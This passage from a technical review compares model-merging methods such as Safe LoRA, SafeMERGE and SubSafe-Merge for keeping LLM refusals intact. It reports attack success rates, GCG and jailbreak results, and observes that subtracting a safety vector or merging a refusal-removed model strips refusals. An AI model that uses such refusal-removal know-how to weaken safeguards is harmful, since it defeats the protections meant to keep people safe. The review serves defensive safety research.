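| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

The abstract reports gains over mixing of up to 10% in safety and 8% in general performance, but these come from different merges. The safety gain comes from the TIES merge of DPO models, which reduced harm by 65.1% against the mixture's 54.7%, leaving about a quarter fewer harmful answers. The same merge lost 7.4 points on ordinary prompts. The 8% gain comes from the linear merge after ordinary fine-tuning, which was 7.5 points less safe than the mixture.

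SLERP was the only merging method that beat mixing the data on both measures under both kinds of training, and its safety advantage was small, at 1.2 and 3.1 points. On average across the four methods, merging ordinary fine-tuned models was 4.6 points worse for safety than mixing the data.

The safety-only DPO model reduced harm more than any merge, and GPT-4 preferred its answers more often than those of the mixture or the TIES merge. This makes the headline result less impressive still, because anyone who wanted the TIES merge's safety would have done better with the safety-only model.

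The table is more encouraging about whether merging can add safety. All eight merges were safer than the parent trained on general data and less safe than the parent trained on safety data. By contrast, several of Hammoud and colleagues' merges were less safe than their least safe parent.

Merging by language also worked. Aakanksha and colleagues trained a separate model for each language on its own mixture with 15% safety data, then merged the models. Compared with one model trained on all the languages together, the merged models reduced harmful answers by up to 6.6 points more and gained up to 3.8 points on ordinary prompts. This is probably the easiest case, because every model had safety training before the merge.

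In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to improve helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. They used DPO to train five versions of each of two aligned models, three for one goal each and two for pairs of goals. They merged each set of five with thirteen methods and compared the results with those from three ways of mixing the same data.

RESM splits each task vector, layer by layer, into directions of decreasing size. It keeps the larger directions, rotates them so that the vectors overlap less, and scales each vector by its share of unusually large weight changes. It calculates the scaling from the weights alone, with no search on test questions.

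Yang and colleagues' harmlessness score averages two benchmarks, which obscures the result on each. Salad-Bench measures whether a model responds safely to harmful requests. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, and a higher score here means fewer mistaken refusals.

| Model | Llama-3-8B, Salad-Bench | Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench | Mistral-7B, Salad-Bench | Mistral-7B, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned starting model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
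| Harmlessness training alone | 92.4 | 27.9 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Weight average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

On Llama, RESM raised the harmlessness average from 59.1 to 79.6, entirely because the model answered more harmless requests. Its safety on harmful requests fell slightly, below that of both the starting model and the best mixture. The gain is still useful because Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses far too much, but it is evidence that merging can reduce over-refusal, not that it adds safety.

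The Mistral result is stronger. Harmlessness training alone made the model safer but also more prone to mistaken refusals. RESM kept most of the safety gain and also reduced mistaken refusals, beating the best mixture on both measures. Honesty fell by less than a point.

On each of the two models, only four of the thirteen merging methods beat the best data mixture on the combined score for all three goals. RESM was among the four on both models. On Llama, ten of the thirteen beat a simple mixture of all the data. How well merging compares therefore depends a great deal on how carefully the data in the mixture was chosen.

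These two studies are the best evidence that safety training can survive a merge, and they share some favourable conditions. All the ingredients came from one checkpoint, which also served as the reference. At least one ingredient had trained on safety data, and in the merge by language all of them had. Both studies also tuned the merge weights. Aakanksha and colleagues used a search, and RESM used the size of the weight changes. Tuning may be the least essential of these conditions, since MergeAlign worked for medicine and finance with both coefficients at 1. Hammoud and colleagues' searches suggest that it matters more when the ingredients include poorly aligned models. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time on the same models.

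### Refusal edits for one category at a time

A company may want a model to refuse a particular kind of request, such as legal advice, and otherwise behave as before. Kasliwal and colleagues built their refusal edits for this purpose, with the formula

θ_new = θ_A + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻).

The method fine-tunes two copies of the aligned model on the same 700 harmful prompts from one category. One copy, θ⁺, learns to refuse them, and the other, θ⁻, to comply. Both runs update only the small set of weights that a search has linked to refusal. The strength α is the value that gives the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones under 10%, or 15% for the health and legal categories.

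MMLU and GSM8K scores fell by at most 2.5 points across the edits to the two main models. Instruction following sometimes fell more. After the edit for sexual content, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score dropped from 73.9% to 65.4%.

For comparison, they also computed the same kind of vector with LoRA on all the linear layers, without restricting the weights. This is close to RESTA's vector, except that they added it to a model that had lost nothing. On Gemma-3-4B, over-refusal rose suddenly as the strength increased:

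| Strength α | Crime requests refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Health requests refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 83.6 | 2.2 | 47.2 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 96.0 | 7.8 | 89.0 | 40.2 |
| 2.0 | 99.2 | 42.0 | 99.0 | 89.2 |

Each harmless column shows results for the vector on its left. If only harmful requests were counted, a strength of 2.0 would look best, but at that strength the health vector makes the model refuse nine in ten harmless prompts. The strength at which the model starts refusing harmless prompts also varies by category, which is a problem for any method that uses one fixed γ for every category.

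Kasliwal and colleagues tested adding separately made safety updates. On Gemma-3-4B, they combined an edit for sexual content with an edit for health advice, neuron by neuron.

| Model | Sexual requests refused (%) | Health requests refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-content edit alone | 88.2 | – | 6.4 |
| Health edit alone | – | 53.0 | 6.0 |
| Both edits | 82.2 | 39.6 | 1.6 |

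They read this as tighter selectivity, because refusals of harmless requests fell. But all three numbers also moved as they would if combining the edits had simply weakened them. To test which explanation is right, one could raise the combined edit's strength until it refuses as many health requests as the single edit, then count refusals of harmless requests again. On Llama-3.2-3B, they report that combinations of two and three categories stayed within about two points of the single edits.

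Safety updates can be combined without cancelling each other out, at least when one team makes them from the same model by the same recipe. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, any two categories shared more than half of their selected weights, so an edit meant to restrict one category can also restrict others. After the crime edit alone, that model refused 97.5% of a set of sexual requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 67.5%.

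### Generating one adapter for a set of policies

In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, instead of combining updates. It converts each written safety policy, on a subject such as privacy or misinformation, into a list of numbers. It then blends the lists for the policies the user has switched on and produces a single LoRA adapter for a reasoning model from the blend. One hypernetwork covers all 2ⁿ possible sets of n policies.

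With every policy on, the share of safe answers rose from 70.8% to 90.1% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 80.0% to 97.6% for one with 7 billion. Putting the policies in the prompt instead gave 87.5% and 93.6%, respectively.

Training never included examples with two policies switched off together, so switching off a pair is a fair test of new combinations. When Pathmanathan and Huang switched off misinformation and privacy on the larger model, explicit reasoning about those policies fell by 77% and 52%, while reasoning about sexual content changed by only 3%. The separation was less clean when they switched off privacy and sexual content, which also changed reasoning about misinformation by 34%, although that policy was still on.

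This is evidence that a network can learn to produce suitable weights for a new set of policies, but it does not test whether safety updates can be combined by adding their weights. The blending happens before any adapter weights exist, and one jointly trained generator makes the whole adapter. Pathmanathan and Huang do not add two generated adapters. They attach each one to an unmodified reasoning model, so the experiment also does not show what happens when a user loads a skill adapter alongside it. Their main results measure safety and policy reasoning but not over-refusal.

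### What the repair can cost

The main objection to adding safety back is that the safety vector may weaken the skill the model gained from fine-tuning. RESTA's worst published case comes from the comparison in SafeMERGE, a later repair method. There, RESTA lowered the score of a Llama-2 model on PubMedQA, the set of biomedical research questions it had been fine-tuned on, from 72.6% to 57.1%.

The loss is not surprising, because Wei and colleagues found that much of refusal relies on weights that are also used for ordinary language. A vector made by fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions will change some of those weights. A smaller γ might have preserved more skill with nearly the same safety. Some of the missing points could also be refusals, since a model scores zero on medical questions it declines to answer. Counting the refusals among its wrong answers would show whether this happened.

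Farn and colleagues' averaging is less likely to cause this kind of damage, because the merged weights lie on the line between those of two working models. For the same reason, it cannot make a model much safer than its aligned parent, and the merged model inherits any weaknesses that parent had.

The tests are also open to objection, because the safety figures above for RESTA, MergeAlign and the averaging method all come from fixed lists of harmful requests with no attack. Ma and colleagues' Qwen merges looked safe on such a list but failed under the GCG attack. A safety vector could have the same weakness if it mainly restores the opening words of refusals that fine-tuning removed, as the shallow-alignment account would predict.

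Kasliwal and colleagues provide the best evidence against this worry. Their edits raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%, depending on the category. Those prompts look little like the ones used in training. But they are a fixed list, and the researchers left testing attacks optimised against the edited model for later work.

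The researchers also note that subtracting the same vector removes refusals, so they plan to publish the strengthened models openly but vet anyone who asks for the vectors.

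## Keeping the merge away from safety-relevant weights

RESTA adds the same safety vector to a fine-tuned model regardless of what the fine-tuning changed, and in one comparison this removed most of a medical model's new skill. A developer can instead edit the fine-tuning update, shrinking, replacing or removing the parts that seem likely to damage refusals. These methods differ in which parts they target.

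### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the change that alignment training made. For each weight matrix they compute

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained,

which is the part of s that belongs to that matrix. Many developers publish both checkpoints, so this step needs no harmful prompts and no extra training. Let ΔW be the update that a LoRA adapter makes to the same matrix. The algorithm has three steps:

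1. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
2. Compute the similarity ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
3. If ρ is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

Multiplying by C gives more weight to the output directions that alignment training changed most and suppresses the others. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that updates pointing away from V weaken refusals.

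Suppose a layer has three outputs and V is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Then ‖V‖ is 0.5, and C multiplies the three outputs by 0.32, 0.18 and 0. An update of (0.2, 0.1, 1) becomes (0.064, 0.018, 0). The cosine similarity between the two updates is 0.21, so at a threshold of 0.35 Safe LoRA replaces the original update with the new one, which is about 6% as long.

A true projection would have returned (0.2, 0.1, 0). C also rescales what it keeps, by factors that add up to ‖V‖. In a matrix with 4,096 output directions, the average factor is therefore ‖V‖/4,096. Unless V is very large, a flagged layer loses most of its update, so replacing ΔW with CΔW nearly restores that layer's aligned weights.

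Hsu and colleagues also give an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took 2.17 seconds to compute, against 0.009 seconds for C. If V is square and has full rank, this formula reduces to the identity matrix and changes nothing. Yet in their test it cut the average harmfulness grade of a maliciously trained model from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale of 1 to 5, so either V did not have full rank or numerical error in the inversion affected the result. C, their default, did slightly better, at 1.055.

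The table shows their main results. In the first two rows, usefulness is a GPT-4 grade from 1 to 10 on open-ended questions; in the others, it is a summary-quality score in percent. ASR here counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Model and training data | Usefulness: aligned | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | ASR: aligned (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Safe LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
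| Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 | 3.0 | 95.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 | 3.0 | 86.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2, dialogue summaries | 34.0 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-2, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 34.0 | 50.7 | 49.8 | 3.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 28.7 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 6.4 | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| Gemma, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 32.4 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 2.1 | 93.3 | 32.4 |

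Applying C to every layer (first row) returned both scores almost exactly to those of the aligned model, as expected if the replacement mostly erases the update. This is a good outcome for a purely harmful adapter, which has no skill worth keeping.

The summary rows are more informative because the adapter had learned something useful. On Llama-2, Hsu and colleagues replaced only 7 of the 64 updated matrices and kept nearly all of the gain in summary quality. On Llama-3, they had to replace about 35% of the matrices, which they attributed to the model's weaker alignment. On Gemma, the method removed most of the damage, but the model still did not refuse about a third of the requests.

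### SafeMERGE

Safe LoRA can only keep or cut what the adapter contains. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test but blend each flagged layer with a second adapter that they trained for safety:

ΔW_new = αΔW_skill + (1 − α)ΔW_safe.

The best values of α were around 0.7 to 0.8, so the safety adapter contributes 20% to 30% of a flagged layer. The adapter was trained on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers, using the sample size that gave the fewest harmful answers, and was reused for every skill. Once it is trained, the test and the blending take a few operations per adapter weight and can run on a CPU.

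They fine-tuned four aligned models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Each cell below gives the share of harmful answers to DirectHarm, a fixed list of harmful requests, and then accuracy on the task, both in percent. "Safety data mixed in" means adding 2,500 safety examples to the task's training data.

| Model and skill | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Safety data mixed in | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
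|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 26.0 | 10.2 / 26.2 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 12.2 / 71.2 | 10.7 / 71.4 | 8.1 / 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 12.5 / 77.4 | 15.1 / 77.9 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 13.7 / 72.7 | 22.3 / 74.4 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 12.5 / 77.8 | 19.4 / 78.1 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

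SafeMERGE led to fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA in all eight combinations of model and skill. Mixing in safety data was as safe as SafeMERGE on Llama-2 with GSM8K, but less safe in the other seven combinations and slightly less accurate in all eight.

On Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models, merging with SafeMERGE led to fewer harmful answers than the aligned model gave, so it did more than restore lost safety. The safety adapter can explain the difference. With that adapter alone, Llama-3.1 answered about 6% of DirectHarm prompts harmfully, against 11.3% for the aligned model. Part of SafeMERGE's advantage over Safe LoRA therefore comes from extra safety training, which Safe LoRA doesn't get.

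The rest should come from choosing the right layers, but the evidence for this is weaker. At the chosen thresholds of around 0.7, the method blends about half of the adapter's matrices: 28 of 64 on Llama-2, 29 of 64 on Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 on the Qwen models.

To justify the similarity test, Djuhera and colleagues replaced it with the distance between the update and its projection. With that version, 17.4% of Llama-3.1's answers were still harmful and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1%. The aligned model scores 73.8% without any fine-tuning on GSM8K, so the distance version damaged the model as well as picking worse layers. Blending the same number of layers chosen at random would be a better control.

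The evaluation has other limitations. The researchers tuned the thresholds on the test sets, as earlier papers had done. For Llama-3.1, they also tuned on a fifth of the data, and report a similar threshold and consistent scores on the rest. They deliberately left out jailbreak attacks and did not report over-refusal, which extra safety training could well increase. Llama-2 scores about 23.5% on MMLU in every condition, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so these scores can't be used to tell whether that model lost ability.

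### LED-Merging

*LED-Merging* (Location-Election-Disjoint, 2025) works with neurons, a finer unit than layers. It uses gradients to select the neurons that matter for each task and keeps the tasks' updates separate to reduce conflicts. A gradient measures how much a model's error changes when a weight changes, so it can identify small but important changes that TIES would trim or outvote.

The experiments merge an aligned Llama-3-8B with specialist models. The merge with a programming specialist had a HarmBench ASR of 14.75%, compared with 61.25% for the specialist alone and 21.5% for the aligned model. The merge with a maths specialist scored 52.4% on GSM8K, compared with 13.1% for task arithmetic and 53.0% for TIES. The maths specialist alone scored 79.0%, so the merge lost about a third of its accuracy.

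The paper interprets an ASR below the aligned model's as strengthened safety. That may be right, but Ma and colleagues' maths merges on Qwen and Llama also had lower ASRs than their aligned models on HarmBench, largely because the judges flagged fewer answers to copyright requests. Breaking down the 14.75% by type of request would show whether the same happened here.

### AlignMerge

The methods so far make separate decisions about layers or neurons. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, treat the whole merge as one optimisation problem, which they call AlignMerge. Let δ be the merged model's displacement from the aligned model and τ_k the task vector of expert k. They look for the δ that minimises

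Σ λ_k‖δ − τ_k‖²_G + a‖Pδ‖²_F + b·max(0, q_min − q(θ_A + δ))².

The first term keeps the merge close to the experts. It measures distance with the Fisher information matrix G, which gives a large weight to directions in which a small step changes the model's predictions a lot. The coefficients λ_k sum to 1 and are larger for experts with better alignment scores.

The second term penalises movement in directions that matter for alignment. F is a Fisher matrix that Roy and colleagues compute from safety prompts and answers, and P projects onto F's main directions.

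The third term is the alignment budget, where q is an alignment score and q_min is a fraction of the aligned model's score, say 95%. The term is zero as long as the merged model's q stays above q_min.

Without the last two terms, the solution is the ordinary weighted average of the task vectors, whatever G is. The penalty changes it by shrinking some directions. If G and F line up with the weights and the merge meets the budget, each weight moves by

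δ = τ̄·g/(g + a·f),

where τ̄ is the average change that the experts made to it, and g and f are its entries in G and F. Take an average task vector of (1, 1), with g equal to 9 and 1, f equal to 4 and 0, and a = 1. The merge moves by (0.69, 1). Raising a to 9 gives (0.2, 1). A direction that is important for both the skill and safety ends up in between, at a point that depends on a.

In each of five model families, Roy and colleagues merged an aligned model, a version of it with extra safety training, and one or two expert models. These are their results for Llama-3-8B.

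| Model | Alignment index | Toxic outputs (%) | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.62 | 18.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained version | 0.78 | 6.1 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Expert 1 | 0.55 | 25.8 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.57 | 24.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| TIES | 0.67 | 17.6 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 |
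| AlignMerge without the penalty | 0.70 | 14.7 | 82.6 | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the budget | 0.71 | 13.9 | 82.3 | 79.0 |

AlignMerge came close to the safety-trained version on safety and to the experts on skill. The abstract's claim that it matches or exceeds the best expert is slightly overstated, since Expert 2 scores about a point higher on instruction following. Removing either of the two extra terms raised the share of toxic outputs by about six points.

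Roy and colleagues call alignment a hard invariant of the merge in their conclusion, but the third term only penalises violations of the budget. In their example, a merge that scores 0.84 against a budget of 0.855 incurs a penalty of 0.000225 before multiplication by b, which a better fit to the experts could easily outweigh. They report budget violations of 3.2% for Llama-3 and 4.7% on average for the other four families.

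The theory also applies only near the aligned model, because the Fisher distance approximates the change in a model's predictions only when its weights change slightly. Roy and colleagues compute the sensitive directions at that model, from one set of safety prompts. The theory therefore does not bound the effect of a merge that ends up far from the aligned model, or the effect of merging on refusals that those prompts do not represent.

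The meaning of the guarantee depends on what the alignment score measures. Borah and colleagues introduced the Alignment Quality Index (AQI) in 2025. It measures how tightly a model's internal activations cluster for safe prompts and for unsafe prompts, and how far apart the two clusters are. It doesn't depend on the model's answers, so a developer can compute it without a judge.

That independence is also a weakness. The models in *DataShield* that were fine-tuned on harmless data refused fewer harmful prompts, but they could have kept much of their AQI because they still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally.

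In its favour, the index ranks the models in the Llama-3 results almost exactly as their toxicity rates do, and Roy and colleagues say it can fall while refusal rates still look stable. But the main results report toxicity and a judge's alignment grade, not ASR, so they don't show whether a high index means the merged model refuses harmful requests.

### SubSafe-Merge

Ma and colleagues turned their overlap score into a repair method, SubSafe-Merge. It uses the safety subspace S, whose directions in each layer form the columns of U, and deletes the part of every task vector that lies inside it:

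θ_merged = θ_A + Σ λ_i(I − UUᵀ)f(τ_i).

Here f is whatever the merging algorithm first does to a task vector, such as trimming in TIES. Like the overlap score, the method needs a version of the aligned model with refusal removed, but no prompts.

In the main test, Ma and colleagues merged the refusal-removed model into its aligned parent at λ = 0.6. They used eight directions per layer, though a single direction worked equally well on Qwen. All figures are percentages, and the GCG columns cover 50 requests.

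| Model | Static ASR: aligned | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | GCG ASR: aligned | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | GSM8K: plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 46.0 | 18.2 | 48 | 54 | 36 | 80 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 30.7 | 18.0 | 22 | 34 | 16 | 69 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 50 | 68 | 66 | 49 | 49 |

The static ASR returned to the aligned level on all three models, and GSM8K scores barely changed. This was an easy test, because the ingredient's task vector lies 99% inside S, so the projection removes nearly all of it and leaves a model very close to the aligned one. The refusal-removed model also brought no maths skill that the method could have lost, since the aligned Qwen scores 80% on GSM8K too. An ingredient that combines a useful skill with the refusal edit would be a harder test.

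The lower GCG rates on Qwen and Llama probably don't reflect added robustness. When Ma and colleagues attacked Qwen with public jailbreak templates, the attacks succeeded 76% of the time against both the SubSafe merge and the aligned model. On Mistral, GCG still succeeded 66% of the time after the repair.

Merging other ingredients into Qwen shows how far the repair depends on overlap:

| Ingredient | Overlap with S | Static ASR, plain merge (%) | Static ASR, SubSafe-Merge (%) |
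|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-removed model that defines S | 0.99 | 46 | 18 |
| Model from another removal method | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
| Alpaca adapter | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |
| Model fine-tuned towards compliance | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |

The aligned Qwen's ASR is about 20%. The projection cannot remove damage that lies outside S, as Ma and colleagues state.

### Why one method keeps what another deletes

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE intervene when an update overlaps little with the subspace they compute, whereas SubSafe-Merge removes the part of an update that overlaps with its own subspace. If all three used the same subspace, these rules would conflict, and at least one would be wrong.

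V covers everything that alignment training changed, including how the model holds a conversation, while S covers almost only refusal. An update that stays within V's main directions resembles changes the aligned model has already been through, and the hypothesis is that such changes are safe. An update with a large component in S directly alters refusal.

For a true projection, the similarity is the square root of the overlap. Ma and colleagues' maths adapters, with an overlap of 0.0012, would therefore have a similarity of about 0.03 to S, while a refusal-removed model would have a similarity close to 1. Applying Safe LoRA's threshold to S would flag every ordinary skill adapter and approve the refusal-removed model, which is the most dangerous one to merge.

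The three-output layer from earlier shows what each rule does. Here its outputs stand for conversation, refusal and everything else, so S is the second output. As before, V has strengths of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and Safe LoRA's threshold is 0.35.

| Update | Similarity to V | Overlap with S | After Safe LoRA | After SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), conversation style | 1.00 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
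| (0.2, 0.1, 1), new skill | 0.21 | 0.01 | (0.064, 0.018, 0) | (0.2, 0, 1) |
| (0, −0.3, 1), skill that weakens refusal | 0.29 | 0.08 | (0, −0.054, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0, −1, 0), refusal removal | 1.00 | 1.00 | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

SubSafe-Merge looks better here only because the example puts all of refusal into S. Real refusals can fail through changes outside S. The maths adapter that weakened Mistral had almost no overlap with S, and Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights did not stop fine-tuning from undoing refusals. Those results support Safe LoRA's broader rule. However, a new skill has to change something that alignment training did not, so the rule will inevitably flag some harmless updates.

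Like the overlap score, both rules ignore sign. The numerator of Safe LoRA's similarity is ‖VᵀΔW‖²/‖V‖, which is never negative. The test therefore cannot detect opposition to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe flagged layers as orthogonal or opposed to it.

In the example, an update equal to −V has a similarity of 0.97, so Safe LoRA would keep it even though it completely undoes alignment training. This happens in practice when a developer computes the task vector of an expert with a pretrained lineage by subtracting the aligned model, because the result contains −s. SubSafe-Merge has the opposite problem, because it would delete a component in S even if that component strengthens refusal.

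One of Hsu and colleagues' results seems to contradict this account. Safe LoRA worked about as well when they rebuilt V by subtracting an aligned model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples, which should give a much narrower V. But they tested this on the purely harmful adapter, for which they normally apply C to every layer. If C mostly shrinks an update towards zero, almost any V would have restored the aligned model there. Repeating the comparison on the summary adapter, with only a few layers flagged, would be a fairer test.

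Ma and colleagues report that SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge perform equally well on the refusal-removed ingredient, with static ASRs of 16.5% and 18.2%, but they tested a different version of SafeMERGE from the one Djuhera and colleagues published. Their version sets a layer's update to zero if too much of it lies in S, which removed 57 of 339 matrices. The published algorithm uses V, flags layers with *low* similarity and blends in a safety adapter. The results therefore compare two ways of cutting S out of a merge, by direction and by whole layer, and are not evidence about Djuhera and colleagues' method.

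Roy and colleagues' description of SafeMERGE also differs from the published algorithm. In their account, SafeMERGE compares the skill update with the safety adapter's update and switches each layer entirely to one or the other. They report that AlignMerge beat it on Llama-3, with 8.3% toxic outputs against 11.8%, but if they implemented what they describe, the result does not apply to the published version.

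### Applying the restrictions to several ingredients

Most of these methods have been tried only on one ingredient at a time, and ingredients that each pass a test can fail it when added together. For example, with the same V, adapters with updates of (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0, 0.6) each have a similarity of 0.8 and pass a threshold of 0.7. Their sum, (0, 0, 1.2), is orthogonal to V, so Safe LoRA would replace it if applied to the merged update. Developers using Safe LoRA or SafeMERGE on a merge should therefore test the total update.

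With task arithmetic, SubSafe-Merge gives the same result whether it projects each task vector before adding them or projects their sum. A model hub could therefore project every uploaded adapter once, and no combination of those adapters, at any strength, would change the weights inside S, although damage outside S could still accumulate. With TIES, the order of projecting and merging matters because the sign vote happens between trimming and adding.

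The table sets out what each method requires.

| Method | Safety data | Less aligned version of the model | Gradients | Ingredients in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | None | Pretrained model | None | One fine-tuned model |
| SafeMERGE | Up to 2,500 examples | Pretrained model | To train the safety adapter once | One skill adapter and the safety adapter |
| LED-Merging | Examples for the gradients | None | To select neurons | Aligned model and a maths or programming specialist |
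| AlignMerge | Safety prompts and answers, and a safety-trained model | None | For the Fisher matrices | Safety-trained model and one or more experts |
| SubSafe-Merge | None | Refusal-removed model | None | One ingredient |
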